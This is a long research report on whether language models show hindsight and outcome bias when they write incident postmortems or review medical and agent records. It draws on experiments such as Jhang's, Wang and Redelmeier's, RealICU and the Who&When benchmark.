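In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), Lorin Hochstein objects to letting language models write incident reports, though not to using them to collect material, which he agrees is tedious. He argues that someone who has to explain an outage in their own words discovers where the explanation doesn't match the evidence. If a model writes the report, nobody does this. The model may invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered, and a reader who doesn't know the system well will accept any plausible story.

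Hochstein thinks using models to write incident reports is more dangerous than using them to write code or fix a live outage. Bad code fails its tests, and a wrong diagnosis during an outage leaves the site down. A wrong report has no such check and looks like any other report, and the harm comes later, if anyone notices it. He also points out that models will not talk to the people involved.

Hochstein is largely right that there is no general test of whether these reports are accurate, although engineers can check parts of them. They can look up a cited message, search the request records for a supposed connection between two systems, or try to reproduce the fault. Reports written by people have no general test either. When Datadog compared its drafts with human postmortems, Le and colleagues could not be sure that the human version was more accurate. But Hochstein's argument applies fully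 to should-have findings, because no experiment on the repaired system will show whether a warning looked clear at 14:02.

One argument for automating incident reviews is that some of the work otherwise doesn't get done. The company incident.io, which sells a tool for this, says in *What does using AI for post-mortems actually mean?* that after an outage everyone is exhausted and has other problems to deal with. It recommends that the model handle "compression" (the timeline, the first draft and a check for gaps) and that people handle "synthesis" (working out why things happened and what to change). Hochstein would probably accept most of this, but not letting the model write the first draft.

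This division is a sensible way to save time, but it does not keep hindsight out of the model's share of the work. To compress a thousand messages into a twenty-line timeline, the model has to select the ones that mattered, and its input includes how the incident ended. The students Fischhoff tested rated the same facts as more or less relevant depending on the ending they had heard. If the model keeps the one warning that came true and drops the thirty that didn't, the engineers who do the synthesis will start from a record that makes the failure look obvious.

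Another advantage is that a model, unlike the engineers, has no earlier forecast to misremember. The engineers' memories complicate Hochstein's point about interviews, because a person who explains on Thursday what they were thinking on Monday may recall being more suspicious than they were. Messages typed during the outage are better evidence, and Palcuie encourages on-call engineers to think out loud in a shared channel, mainly so that the next shift can follow. But engineers don't type everything they think, and only an interview is likely to reveal that one of them saw the disk warning and took it for the one that had fired every night that week. Software engineers can usually be interviewed after an incident, unlike the crew at Cali, who died in the crash. A model could at least draft the questions for them, and Palcuie's todos are a simple form of this.

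Models can also apply the same template to every incident, whereas Zalando's postmortems vary widely in depth and clarity. A shared template makes reviews easier to compare but not more accurate, and Claude repeated the same error about the lost cache consistently. If a model has a hindsight bias, using it for every review would slant the company's whole archive in the same direction, while human authors would have differed. Palcuie has a related worry that unchecked postmortems will spread and that models will later read them as a record of what happened.

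None of these writers offers data on whether teams learn less from generated reports, so Hochstein's main fear is still untested. For an outage that would otherwise get no review, a marked draft is probably better than nothing. For a serious outage, where someone's judgment is in question, his objections are strong enough that a person who has spoken to those involved should write the findings about people.

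### Measuring hindsight bias in generated reviews

Datadog, Zalando and Palcuie do not report measuring hindsight bias in the reviews their models write. Datadog came closest when it asked people who had written earlier postmortems to compare them with generated drafts about the same incidents. One of its five questions, headed "Objectivity", was about "bias, personal opinions, blaming, or subjective interpretations". Respondents to that question would notice an insult, and perhaps a sentence calling someone careless. They would be much less likely to object to a draft that called a warning clear, because they also knew how the incident had ended and may have found the description accurate.

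Zalando's error rates cover invented facts and wrongly blamed technologies. Palcuie's todos depend on the model flagging its own uncertainty, which would not help with a judgment that seems certain only because the outcome is known. To measure hindsight bias, a company would need to compare the model's judgments with ones made without knowledge of the outcome. Datadog's tool already collects alerts and messages and runs several prompts separately. It could give one session the record up to a decision and another the whole record, and have both estimate how likely an outage had looked when the decision was made.

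## Direct tests of hindsight bias in language models

Researchers have tested how knowing the outcome affects a language model's judgment, but on simpler material than incident records, mainly management scenarios, very short stories and medical cases. The results differ. Some older models gave nearly opposite judgments of the same treatment depending on whether the patient died, while several models from 2026 rated an outcome as slightly less likely after learning that it had happened.

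### Hindsight in written text

Only two of the three components of hindsight bias, inevitability and foreseeability, can apply to a model with no earlier forecast to misremember. It could learn both from its training text, because people write most accounts of events afterwards. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a study of financial prediction, makes this point about news. The training data may contain both a report that a company announced a loan and a later article saying that its share price then jumped. A model trained on both can connect the announcement with the jump, although nobody reading the first report when it came out could have done so.

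That gives a model knowledge of particular events, and the model could also learn a way of writing about events in general. Aileen Oeberst and colleagues (2018) looked for hindsight bias in Wikipedia by comparing versions of articles from before and after an event. Most showed no sign of it, but those about disasters did. In a further experiment, biased articles produced hindsight bias in readers who had not known about the event. Meuer and colleagues (2022), who studied what makes written work biased in this way, also found the bias in Wikipedia articles.

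The exception for disasters gives some reason to expect hindsight bias in incident reviews, because an outage resembles a disaster more than an election or a sports final. Models also learn how to write these reviews from public postmortems, which exist only because something failed. But the training text also includes a great deal of psychology, including Fischhoff's experiments and many warnings about hindsight, and it is hard to say in advance which influence would be stronger. None of the tests below traces a model's answers back to its training data.

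### Estimating what other people thought

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias and had GPT-4o fill them in five times for each of 200 management scenarios, which gave 1,000 tests per bias.

In the hindsight test, a model reads about an uncertain quantity, along with a verbal description of how independent evaluators assessed it. The model then judges what their estimate was, on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. In a separate session, it gets the same text plus the true value, which the evaluators did not know. If the second answer is closer to the true value than the first, Malberg and colleagues count the difference as hindsight bias. The task resembles Fischhoff's third experiment, in which students guessed what uninformed students had answered.

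Suppose the evaluators called a new drug "promising". Without the true value, the model guesses that they expected 60% of patients to respond. With the information that 90% did respond, it guesses 80%. The distance from the truth has shrunk from 30 points to 10, and the score is the reduction divided by the larger distance:

(30 − 10) / 30 = 0.67

A score of 1 means the second answer equaled the true value, 0 means the two answers were equally far from it, and a negative score means the second answer was farther away.

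All 20 models had positive averages on this test. The overall average was 0.33, compared with 0.01 for a program that picked answers at random. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.53, while the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17. The lowest score, 0.12, was from the smallest Llama model, but that model failed to choose an option in a third of all the tests, so its score means little.

These scores don't measure movement in percentage points. If the true value is 90%, a move from 80% to 90% scores 1, while a move from 10% to 60% scores 0.63, although it is five times as large. An average of 0.33 is therefore evidence of the direction of the effect, but little evidence of how far a typical answer moved.

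It is also unclear how much of the movement is a mistake. "Promising" is vague, and competent evaluators tend to be near the truth, so the true value is reasonable evidence of what they meant. This is Hedden's argument again, and it applies unusually well here because the model has so little other evidence. Determining how far a model should move would require knowing how accurate such evaluators usually are.

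The models are also old, with none released after 2024. They include GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models may not be less biased, because across all 30 biases Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and how biased it was.

### The same story with and without its outcome

The most careful test of hindsight bias so far is Experiment B in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, November 2026), which reports five experiments on bias. Experiment B uses 90 short everyday situations from a public collection, each with two possible outcomes. Jhang asked every question in a separate session with no memory of the others, and published the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the main data.

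An invented item in this style is "A woman leaves her bicycle unlocked outside a shop." In one outcome somebody steals it, and in the other she finds it where she left it. The model estimates the probability of each outcome under four conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight (F) | The situation | How likely the outcome is |
| Hindsight with an ignore instruction (HI) | The situation and the outcome | What it would have predicted "from the situation alone", setting the outcome aside |
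| Hindsight without the instruction (HP) | The situation and the outcome | The same backward-looking question |
| Confirmation (PO) | The situation and the outcome | The foresight question again |

Jhang calculates the shift by subtracting the foresight estimate from the hindsight estimate for each outcome and averaging the two differences. With an ignore instruction, the formula is:

b = ½ × [(HI₁ − F₁) + (HI₂ − F₂)]

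The subscripts stand for the two outcomes. If a model's foresight estimates for the bicycle are 20% for theft and 75% for no theft, and its estimates with the ignore instruction are 18% and 72%, then b = ½ × (−2 − 3) = −2.5 points. Replacing HI with HP gives b_HP, the shift without the instruction. If the estimates without the instruction are 22% and 74%, b_HP is 0.5 points, and removing the instruction raises the shift by 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3 points.

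The confirmation condition partly checks comprehension. A model that has just been told that the bicycle was stolen should give a probability at or near 100%, so Jhang measures the error as the average of 100 − PO. The difference PO − F instead measures how much the answer to the same question changes when the prompt includes the outcome.

The test gives different sessions opposite outcomes of the same story, so a model can't score high just because the true outcome was always the likelier one. Fischhoff ruled out the same explanation by giving some of his students false outcomes.

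Jhang formally tested four of the six configurations to see whether b was above zero, and all four gave the opposite result.

| Model and reasoning effort | Average shift with the ignore instruction | Effect of removing the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium | More than 1.23 points below foresight | No confirmed increase |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | More than 1.84 points below | +3.93 points |
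| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | More than 0.29 points below | No confirmed increase |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | More than 2.42 points below | +0.85 points |

The figures in the middle column are statistical limits, so the averages are further below zero. Fischhoff's students, who were given a similar instruction, were 9.2 points above foresight.

The models were instructed to set the outcome aside, and overcorrection may partly explain Sonnet's low estimates, which rose by almost four points when the instruction was removed. But something other than the instruction must have lowered Flash's estimates at high effort. With the instruction, they were at least 2.42 points below foresight, and removing it raised them by only 0.85 points, which still left them at least about a point and a half below.

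The figure of 3.93 for Sonnet is the difference between two groups of sessions that both knew the outcome, so it is not a hindsight shift. Measured from foresight, Sonnet's shift without the instruction is about two points at most and could be zero or negative.

Jhang does not identify a cause for the negative shifts, but the wording of the questions may be one. The foresight question asks how likely something is, while the hindsight questions ask what the model would have predicted, which may lead to more cautious answers whether or not the model knows the outcome. The experiment has no condition that uses the hindsight wording without revealing an outcome, and adding one would help test this explanation.

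The foresight estimates may also reflect some knowledge of the outcomes. The situations come from a test published in 2011, in which one of the two outcomes is marked as the right answer. A model that learned those answers in training already has something like outcome knowledge before it is told the outcome. This would raise some of the foresight estimates and make the shift look smaller. Jhang therefore describes b as a shift in reconstructed predictions, not as a pure measure of hindsight bias.

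### Small shifts and the format of the answer

All these effects are small. Before the main data collection, Jhang set five percentage points as the smallest effect worth caring about, and neither increase in the table reaches it. They are also no larger than the effects of changing how the model has to answer.

Jhang asked every question in two formats. In one, the model gave a single number. In the other, it gave five estimates with weights, and a program calculated their weighted average. For Flash at high effort with the ignore instruction, the second format raised the shift by 4.53 points. The shift in the single-number format was at least 2.42 points below zero, so changing the format could be enough to make it positive.

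The models' probability estimates can be rough even on the confirmation questions, which ask about something the prompt has just stated as fact. The five-estimate format reduced Sonnet's error on these questions by 4.19 points, so its error with a single estimate was at least that large, and it gave the stated facts an average probability of no more than about 96%. With five estimates, the error of the open model gpt-oss-120b grew by 10.68 points. A hindsight shift of two points is hard to interpret when a model is several points off on a question with a known answer.

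This is a reason for designers of review tools to use the same question and the same answer format in sessions that are given the outcome and sessions that aren't. If one session gives a percentage and the other writes a paragraph, any difference between them might come from the format rather than from hindsight.

The average in percentage points can also hide effects on rare events. A two-point rise barely changes an estimate of 50%, but it triples an estimate of 1%. This matters for serious outages because the change in odds among Fischhoff's students also tended to be larger for unlikely outcomes. In most of Jhang's situations, both outcomes are ordinary. An experiment on incidents should therefore report the change in odds as well as in percentage points.

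### Clinical timelines

Misaki Matsuura and colleagues (2026) used material closer to a log in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*, which examines how seeing future data affects a language model's judgment. According to Jhang, they compared clinical timelines and found shifts that depended on the outcome and were consistent with hindsight. Zhu and colleagues also cite the paper as a study of exposure to future data.

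Like the timeline in an incident postmortem, a patient's timeline arranges scattered records in order, and readers tend to accept that order as fact before they reach any interpretation. If later data changes how a model judges a timeline, the distortion could enter a review well before the section on causes.

But this kind of shift isn't necessarily an error. A blood test on Tuesday morning can be good evidence that an infection began on Monday night, just as a crash at 14:40 can show that a disk had been failing since noon. To tell a sound inference from hindsight bias, an experiment would need separate questions about when the infection began and what the doctor could have known on Monday night.

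### Judging the decision instead of the risk

*Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) found a far larger effect when models judged medical care. GPT-4 and an early Gemini model answered ten clinical cases, each designed to reveal one bias, as various invented clinicians. In one case, set in an emergency department, the models rated the treatment as inappropriate in 85% of responses when the patient later died and in none when the patient recovered.

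Wang and Redelmeier call this hindsight bias. Under this report's definition it is outcome bias, because the models judged the quality of the care and did not estimate how likely the patient had been to die. Among the Dutch doctors Plaum and colleagues tested, the largest comparable difference was 40 points, between those who did not know the outcome and those who knew it was bad. Wang and Redelmeier report that the models' biases across their ten cases were generally larger than those earlier research had found in practicing clinicians.

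The comparison with doctors needs some care, however. If 85 of 100 doctors call a treatment inappropriate, 85 people have reached that view, with varying firmness, whereas the same answer in 85 of 100 sessions with a model mostly reflects how consistently one system's judgment falls on one side of a cutoff. A model that would rate the care 5.2 out of 10 when the patient recovers and 4.8 when the patient dies could, if asked only whether the care was appropriate, answer yes every time in the first case and no every time in the second. The percentages would then differ by 100 points, although the ratings differed by only 0.4. Wang and Redelmeier also found that the characteristics of the invented clinicians made very little difference, which suggests that the responses were less independent than those of real doctors.

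The result can still cause harm, because post-incident reviews usually contain verdicts and few numbers. A report either includes the phrase "inadequate testing" or leaves it out, so a model that comes close to using the phrase after a lucky release, but uses it only after unlucky ones, would treat two identical teams very differently.

Having the models play clinicians may also have contributed to the effect. People show outcome bias, so a model that imitates a person well should show it too. This is useful for some research. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), for example, is a dataset for building "digital twins", simulations of particular people based on their earlier answers, and a good twin has to reproduce the person's biases. Incident tools sometimes assign a role too, for example by telling the model to act as a senior reliability engineer. People who write such prompts don't intend to ask for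 the engineer's biases, but the prompts don't exclude them.

*Twin-2K-500* also contains a version of Baron and Hershey's question about the heart operation. The stated risk of death is 8% when the operation succeeds and 2% when the patient dies, so the decision to operate was better in the case that ended badly. People still rated that decision lower, at 0.88 on the scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.66 for the riskier operation that succeeded. In a later wave of the same survey, the ratings were 1.04 and 1.64.

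These answers came from people, but the design would suit models because both texts state the risk. A reviewer who rates the 2% operation below the 8% operation therefore can't defend the rating by saying that the death revealed a higher risk. For software, a test could describe one release that had a 2% chance of causing an outage and did cause one, and another that had an 8% chance and went smoothly. The items would have to be new, because Baron and Hershey published theirs in 1988 and a recent model may well recognize them and give the textbook answer.

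### Why the results differ

Malberg et al. and Wang and Redelmeier found clear hindsight bias in models from 2024 or earlier, while Jhang found almost none in models from 2026. Newer models may be less prone to it, but these studies can't establish that, because their tests differ in many other ways and none gave the same questions to both generations.

The question the model is asked probably matters at least as much. Jhang gave the model a situation with nobody to blame and asked for the probability of a simple event. Malberg and colleagues asked for other people's estimate but described it only vaguely, so the true value was the most precise information in the prompt. Wang and Redelmeier asked the model to judge somebody's conduct.

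Two of the studies also tested base-rate neglect, the tendency to overlook how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test, and their results give this some support. GPT-4 and the early Gemini model showed no significant bias, correcting for false positives in 94% of responses to one version of the case and 93% of responses to the other. Most of the models in Jhang's study answered such problems almost perfectly when they gave a single number. A model can calculate the answer to a base-rate problem, but no formula gives the right verdict on a doctor's treatment or an engineer's decision. The model has to rely on something else, and the most striking fact in the story is how it ended.

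If this is right, better reasoning would reduce hindsight bias first on questions with a numerical answer, and might do much less for findings about what someone should have done. This is only a conjecture from three studies with different designs. One way to test it would be to give one model a set of decisions and ask it for both the probability that each would fail and a verdict on the person who made it.

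### What this means for root-cause findings

A root-cause finding can name a fault, a decision or a missing rule. These experiments give no reason for concern about findings that name a fault, such as a program that stopped deleting old files and filled the disk, because none of the tests penalizes a model for tracing a failure back to its mechanism.

Findings that name a decision or a missing rule are different because they usually combine two claims. "The outage happened because the engineer ignored the warning" states that acting on the warning would have prevented the outage, which may be true. It also implies that the engineer should have acted. Jhang's results suggest that a recent model could estimate the risk at 14:02 without much distortion if asked for a probability. Wang and Redelmeier's results suggest that the model could still judge the engineer harshly for reasons other than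 its risk estimate.

A prompt that separates the two claims would make such a mismatch visible. The model would first state what the engineer's action changed, then estimate how likely an outage had looked beforehand, and then say whether the response was reasonable. If it puts the risk at 5% and calls the inaction careless, a reader can ask why. The company should also decide in advance what level of risk calls for action, like the 10% threshold in the drawbridge experiment. A four-point shift in the estimate would then leave the verdict unchanged for a risk of 40% or 1%, but a shift from 8% to 12% could change it from reasonable to negligent.

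A company could also test for outcome bias by changing the ending. It would give some sessions the record up to 14:02 followed by the outage, and others the same record followed by a note that the disk stopped filling at 91%. It would then ask both groups whether the engineer's response at 14:02 was reasonable, not what the root cause was, since nothing failed in the second version. If only the sessions shown the outage call the response unreasonable, the ending caused that judgment.

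Even that test would not show whether knowing the outcome changes what a model includes in a review. Jhang's models received a short story with a situation and an outcome, and had nothing to leave out. A model that reviews an outage also has to choose which lines belong in the timeline. Jhang did not measure whether the outcome affects that choice, and neither did Malberg and colleagues or Wang and Redelmeier. A model could therefore give the same risk estimate whether or not it knows the outcome, and still write a slanted timeline.

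## Language models reading medical records with the ending known

A hospital record resembles an incident log much more than Jhang's short stories do, because it is long, mostly routine and chronological. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from intensive care in which half an hour produced 68 entries, and some of the stays in the study lasted more than 1,000 hours. Parts of the record also come from people who already knew the outcome.

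| Part of a hospital record | Counterpart after an outage | When it enters the record |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, blood tests | Measurements and log lines | As events happen |
| Note on arrival | First alert or ticket | Near the start |
| Discharge summary | Chat summary or postmortem | After the result |
| Final diagnosis code | Severity or root-cause label | After the result |

A late entry in a medical record is easy to mistake for an early one. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of 92 studies predicting events during a hospital stay found that 37 had used diagnosis codes that hospitals finalize only after discharge. A company would make the same mistake if it gave a model an incident's final severity label and asked how serious the incident had looked at first.

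### Picking out the telling evidence

Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, measured how much easier it is to find the important facts in a case once all of them are visible. Ling split 181 medical cases into single facts, such as a symptom or a test result, and had the model DeepSeek V3.2 work on them under three conditions:

- Fullsight: the model reads the whole case and gives a diagnosis. Ling kept only cases that the model got right this way.
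- Foresight: the model starts with the patient's first complaint and asks for one piece of information at a time. A program returns a matching fact if the case contains one.
- Hindsight: the model reads all the facts, but not the diagnosis, and ranks the six most useful.

In the last two conditions, a fresh session read the first complaint and the facts gathered, and made a diagnosis. The diagnosis was correct in 33.1% of cases after three foresight requests and in 73.5% with the top three facts chosen in hindsight, a gap of 40.3 points.

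Wasted requests explain some of this. The program often found no match or returned a fact the model already had, so three requests produced only 2.09 facts on average. When Ling shortened each hindsight list to the number of facts obtained in foresight for the same case, the hindsight figure was still 63.0%.

In one case, a 22-year-old man has a swollen, painful ring finger. Over six requests, the model received information about the swelling, a tender joint, his blood pressure and an X-ray, and diagnosed an infection. With the whole case visible, it ranked two other facts first: the injury involved pulling on a jersey, and he could not bend the end of the finger. Those two facts were enough to diagnose the actual problem, a torn tendon. The program contributed to the earlier misdiagnosis by returning his blood pressure when the model requested blood tests.

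This gap does not measure hindsight bias, because a model given every result can identify which questions would have helped. Ling acknowledges this information advantage. The choice of cases also favors hindsight, because the model could solve all of them when it had every fact. It may have worked out the diagnosis first and then picked the facts that supported it. The model would show hindsight bias if it concluded that the doctor should have asked about the jersey straight away, but Ling did not ask it to judge the doctor.

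Ling tested whether the missing facts mattered. In a panel of 33 cases, adding the top-ranked missing fact to a case misdiagnosed without knowledge of the ending corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another unseen fact. This suggests that the fact would have helped, but not that someone should have found it.

People who read a postmortem's timeline are in much the same position as the sessions that read the hindsight facts, so they are likely to overestimate how easy the problem was to spot.

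### Three channels for the diagnosis

Ling's model chose its facts as an explicit step. In ordinary records, somebody has already made the selection and it is harder to see. Zhu and colleagues looked for this in the tests that researchers use for diagnostic agents. In such a test, an agent reads a short case, orders examinations and gives a diagnosis. The cases come from old hospital records, so when the agent orders an examination that the patient never had, a second model, called the simulator, makes up a result. Matsuura and colleagues had studied models that see a patient's future data, whereas Zhu and colleagues asked how knowledge of the diagnosis gets into the test material. They examined three channels:

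1. The simulator's input may name the final diagnosis.
2. The simulator may read a patient history taken from the discharge summary.
3. The agent may read a case description based on that summary.

To measure the effects of the diagnosis and the history, Zhu and colleagues ran simulators with both, with the history alone, and with only the patient's sex and main complaint. A statistical program trained on real laboratory results then predicted the diagnosis from the simulated ones. Adding the diagnosis to the history improved the program's accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Compared with sex and complaint alone, the history and diagnosis together raised the probability that the program gave to the true diagnosis by 1.4 to 5.9 points, a small increase that Zhu and colleagues attribute to the history.

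The third channel had a much larger effect, producing the accuracy gap described earlier between texts based on later notes and a text rebuilt mostly from arrival records. The gap also appeared in 1,091 other patients, at 11.1 points for case summaries and 18.1 points for discharge histories. Turning the rebuilt text into a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, so writing style was not the reason for the gap.

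Builders of these tests try to prevent leaks by rejecting summaries that state the diagnosis. When Zhu and colleagues applied such a filter, it rejected 34.6% of the summaries, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a word from the diagnosis. Other words point to the diagnosis without naming it. "Melena", for instance, means black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut. The text alone doesn't show whether the patient reported this on arrival or the summary's writer included it because the bleeding turned out to matter.

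Agents that could order examinations depended less on the text. Six such agents, with access to real results, scored 7.2 points higher with the summaries and 12.5 points higher with the discharge histories. Access to raw logs would probably make an incident reviewer less dependent on the ticket too, but the ticket's wording could still bias the review.

Although the simulators leaked little overall, some made individual results more typical of the disease. Sometimes a patient's test comes back normal even though the disease usually makes it abnormal. One simulator replaced 61% of these normal results with the usual abnormal one when it had the history and diagnosis, compared with 39% when it had only the complaint. A model that fills a gap in an incident record could make the same mistake by supplying the error message that such an outage normally produces.

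### Tickets, chat summaries and incident titles

Suppose the disk warning at 14:02 was one of twelve alerts that afternoon. After the crash, someone opens a ticket titled "Site down, disk full on server 3" and adds a summary of the team's chat. The company wants a model to judge the engineer's decision at 14:02, so it removes the title and every mention of the crash. The summary still describes server 3 and its storage but leaves out the other eleven alerts. The model could guess what failed from that selection alone.

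Masking words that reveal the outcome can make it easier to predict. When Zhu and colleagues replaced diagnosis terms with a placeholder, a text classifier's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 52.5%, apparently because the placeholder was a clue. Deleting the terms did not have this effect. It is safer to leave out later summaries and use what people wrote at the time.

A company could also measure how much its tickets reveal about the cause. It would have a model guess the cause from the first version of each ticket and a separate session guess from the final version. Messages that responders sent in the first few minutes would help show which of the added details people already knew. Zhu and colleagues could not check this because their hospital database has no bedside notes from emergency doctors.

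### Judging care with the whole record

Shen and colleagues gave a model the complete record and had it review earlier care, much as an incident reviewer does. They divided 94 intensive care stays into half-hour windows. Senior physicians read each full record and labeled 930 of these windows, recording whether the patient was improving or deteriorating, which problems were urgent, which actions were appropriate and which would be dangerous. The physicians rated 72% of 2,196 recorded actions as best practice, 22% as acceptable and only 5% as potentially harmful.

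Shen and colleagues gave the same task to Gemini 3.1 Pro, also with the full record, to label more windows than physicians could. The prompt includes the rule "Do NOT conflate outcome with care quality" and a reminder that a patient may deteriorate despite excellent care. But the model must also consider "the eventual outcome known to you" when rating an action, without expecting "impossible foresight". These instructions are hard to follow together because the model has to use the outcome and still be fair to people who didn't know it.

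The model's labels agreed closely with the physicians'. Shen and colleagues report F1 scores, which reach 1 only if the model gives every label the physicians gave and no others. The scores were 0.987 for both the patient's condition and urgent problems, 0.964 for dangerous actions and 0.895 for recommended actions. Labeling recommended actions, the task with the lowest score, is the most like judging what someone should have done, and the physicians also agreed least with each other on it.

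The physicians also knew the outcome, so high agreement does not show that the labels are free of hindsight bias. If the model and the physicians both overrated how foreseeable a collapse was, they would still agree. Shen and colleagues also discarded labels on which the physicians disagreed, so the comparison leaves out some of the hardest judgments.

One of their results could be a sign of hindsight bias. They averaged the model's labels over each stay and found that patients who later died already had worse labels at admission than those who survived. They take this as evidence that the labels make sense, and it may be, since sicker patients are more likely to die. But the same pattern would appear if the model gave patients worse labels because they had died. Giving the model each record only up to the window it is labeling could help separate the two explanations.

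The labels then became the standard for scoring models that could not see later events. The best of these systems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.365 on the patient's condition, compared with 0.987 for the same model with the full record. Shen and colleagues conclude that models have enough medical knowledge but are poor at weighing evidence as it arrives. That probably explains part of the gap, but some labels may also rest on later events, in which case the test penalizes a model for not knowing something nobody could have known at the time.

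### Separating the decision from the result

Chen and colleagues tried harder to keep hindsight out. They replayed 300 medical cases in stages and had AI systems make decisions at each stage using only the evidence available by then. A separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged those decisions. They gave it the final diagnosis but not later test results or what the clinicians did next.

Chen and colleagues cite Caplan's study of anesthesiologists as a reason for caution, and their prompt contains explicit rules against hindsight. The judge must assess each decision on the evidence available at the time and accept reasonable alternatives. It may not penalize a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supported it. It must also rate potential harm by what could foreseeably have happened, so a risky discharge should get the same rating even if the patient recovered.

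Another rule would be useful in incident reviews. An omission counts as an error only if the action was due at that stage or the system expressly declined it, and the judge may not count the same omission again at later stages. This limits the number of omissions a judge can count as errors, which would otherwise be endless.

Even with these rules, the judge rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, while clinicians rated 23.5% that way. The clinicians also knew the diagnosis and saw the same evidence, so outcome knowledge alone can't explain the difference. The judge may simply have rated harshly. In the hospital cases, it gave its top mark for clinical soundness to only 6 of 2,735 decisions. GPT-6.1 Sol rated potential harm more leniently on a sample of the same cases. The clinicians also often disagreed with each other about harm. Running the judge without the diagnosis would show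 how well the rules work, but Chen and colleagues do not report doing this.

In one test, the systems making the decisions received the complete record. The prompt stated the time of the decision, and each piece of evidence had a random code, so citations of later results were easy to detect. In 51.2% of decisions before the final stage, the systems explicitly relied on results that did not exist yet. The share ranged from 21.6% for one model to 83.9% for another.

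An incident-review tool could use the same codes. If every log line had one and the model had to cite the codes for its evidence, a program could reject any finding about 14:02 that cited a line from 14:31. The check would miss later information that influenced the model without being cited. For example, when given the complete record, Gemma-3-27B ordered fewer immediate tests at admission and more treatments, as though it already had the test results.

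### How far the comparison with logs goes

The parallel is closest for written text. Discharge summaries and postmortems both compress a long record around an ending that the author knows.

The comparison with incident reviews is weaker for what the model has to judge. The man's tendon was already torn when he reached the doctor, so a later test could reveal the existing injury. At 14:02 the outage had not happened and might never have. The experiments by Ling and by Zhu and colleagues are about diagnosis, so they are better evidence about finding causes than about judging how likely a failure looked in advance. The other two studies are closer to incident review because they include judgments about what could happen to the patient next.

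Events are easier to date in software logs than in medical records. In the hospital records that Chen and colleagues used, the timing of 345 of 999 events had to be inferred. They released uncertain events on the latest plausible day, so that a dating mistake would withhold information rather than reveal it too early. The same rule would suit undated remarks in a chat summary.

An industrial plant is more like a patient than a website is. Plant sensors and hospital monitors cover only what someone decided to measure, and the Moerdijk reactor had too few sensors to show the hot spots. Software engineers can often test a suspected cause by reproducing the fault on a test system, but nobody can rerun a patient's illness or restart an exploded reactor.

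## Finding the decisive mistake in an AI agent's log

Developers can often return an AI agent to the point before a mistake and let it try again, which is impossible with an illness. A full agent log also contains every text the model received and every action it took, whereas the Cali investigators could not tell what the pilots had typed. This makes agents good subjects for testing claims about what someone should have done. So far, researchers have mostly tested whether a language model can read another agent's log and name the faulty step.

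### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a test containing the logs of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In these systems, several language models with different roles, such as browsing the web or checking results, take turns on one task. A program assembled the team for 126 of the runs, and their logs are 5 to 10 steps long. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, and their logs have up to 130 steps.

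The model under test has to find the decisive error, which is a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Everything before it stays the same, and the later steps are assumed to adjust correctly. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Zhang and colleagues write Z = 1 for a run that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds:

the mistake at step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

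*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent compares the top ten films on two lists and mistakes the eleventh film on one list for the tenth. The team then answers that the lists share five films, when the correct number is six. Step 16 is the decisive error, and because the agent already had the ranking, a reviewer could find it without knowing how the run ended.

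The benchmark includes only failed runs, so the three experts who labeled the logs knew that each run had failed. Their guidelines required them to blame one agent and one step for each failure, even if no agent had made an obvious mistake. This rule produces a finding that an agent should have acted differently, even when every action was reasonable at the time. The experts also had to judge from the log whether a correction would have saved the run, because the labeling procedure did not include rerunning it. They spent about 84 hours on the labeling and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion.

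### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log up to the current step and says whether the latest action contains an error that could hinder the task. The search ends at the first "yes".
- By halves: the model says which half of the log contains the decisive mistake, then receives only that half, and continues until one step is left.

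They ran each method with and without the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Method | Correct answer given? | Assembled teams: right agent | Right step | Magentic-One: right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All at once | No | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| All at once | Yes | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | No | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
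| Step by step | Yes | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| By halves | No | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| By halves | Yes | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

Averaged over the four conditions, reading the whole log at once was best at identifying the agent at fault (53.5%), and reading step by step was best at identifying the mistaken step (14.2%). When the correct answer was not provided, every method found the right step in the short logs less often than random guessing would. The Magentic-One figures come from few logs, and the difference between 8.8% and 7.0% is a single case.

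Reading step by step is close to judging from a truncated log. The prompt describes the conversation as "ongoing", includes an instruction not to be overly critical and doesn't mention a failure. The prompts for the other two methods mention that the agents got the task wrong. The step-by-step method may find the right step more often because the model doesn't know the ending, but the difference in prompts alone doesn't establish this.

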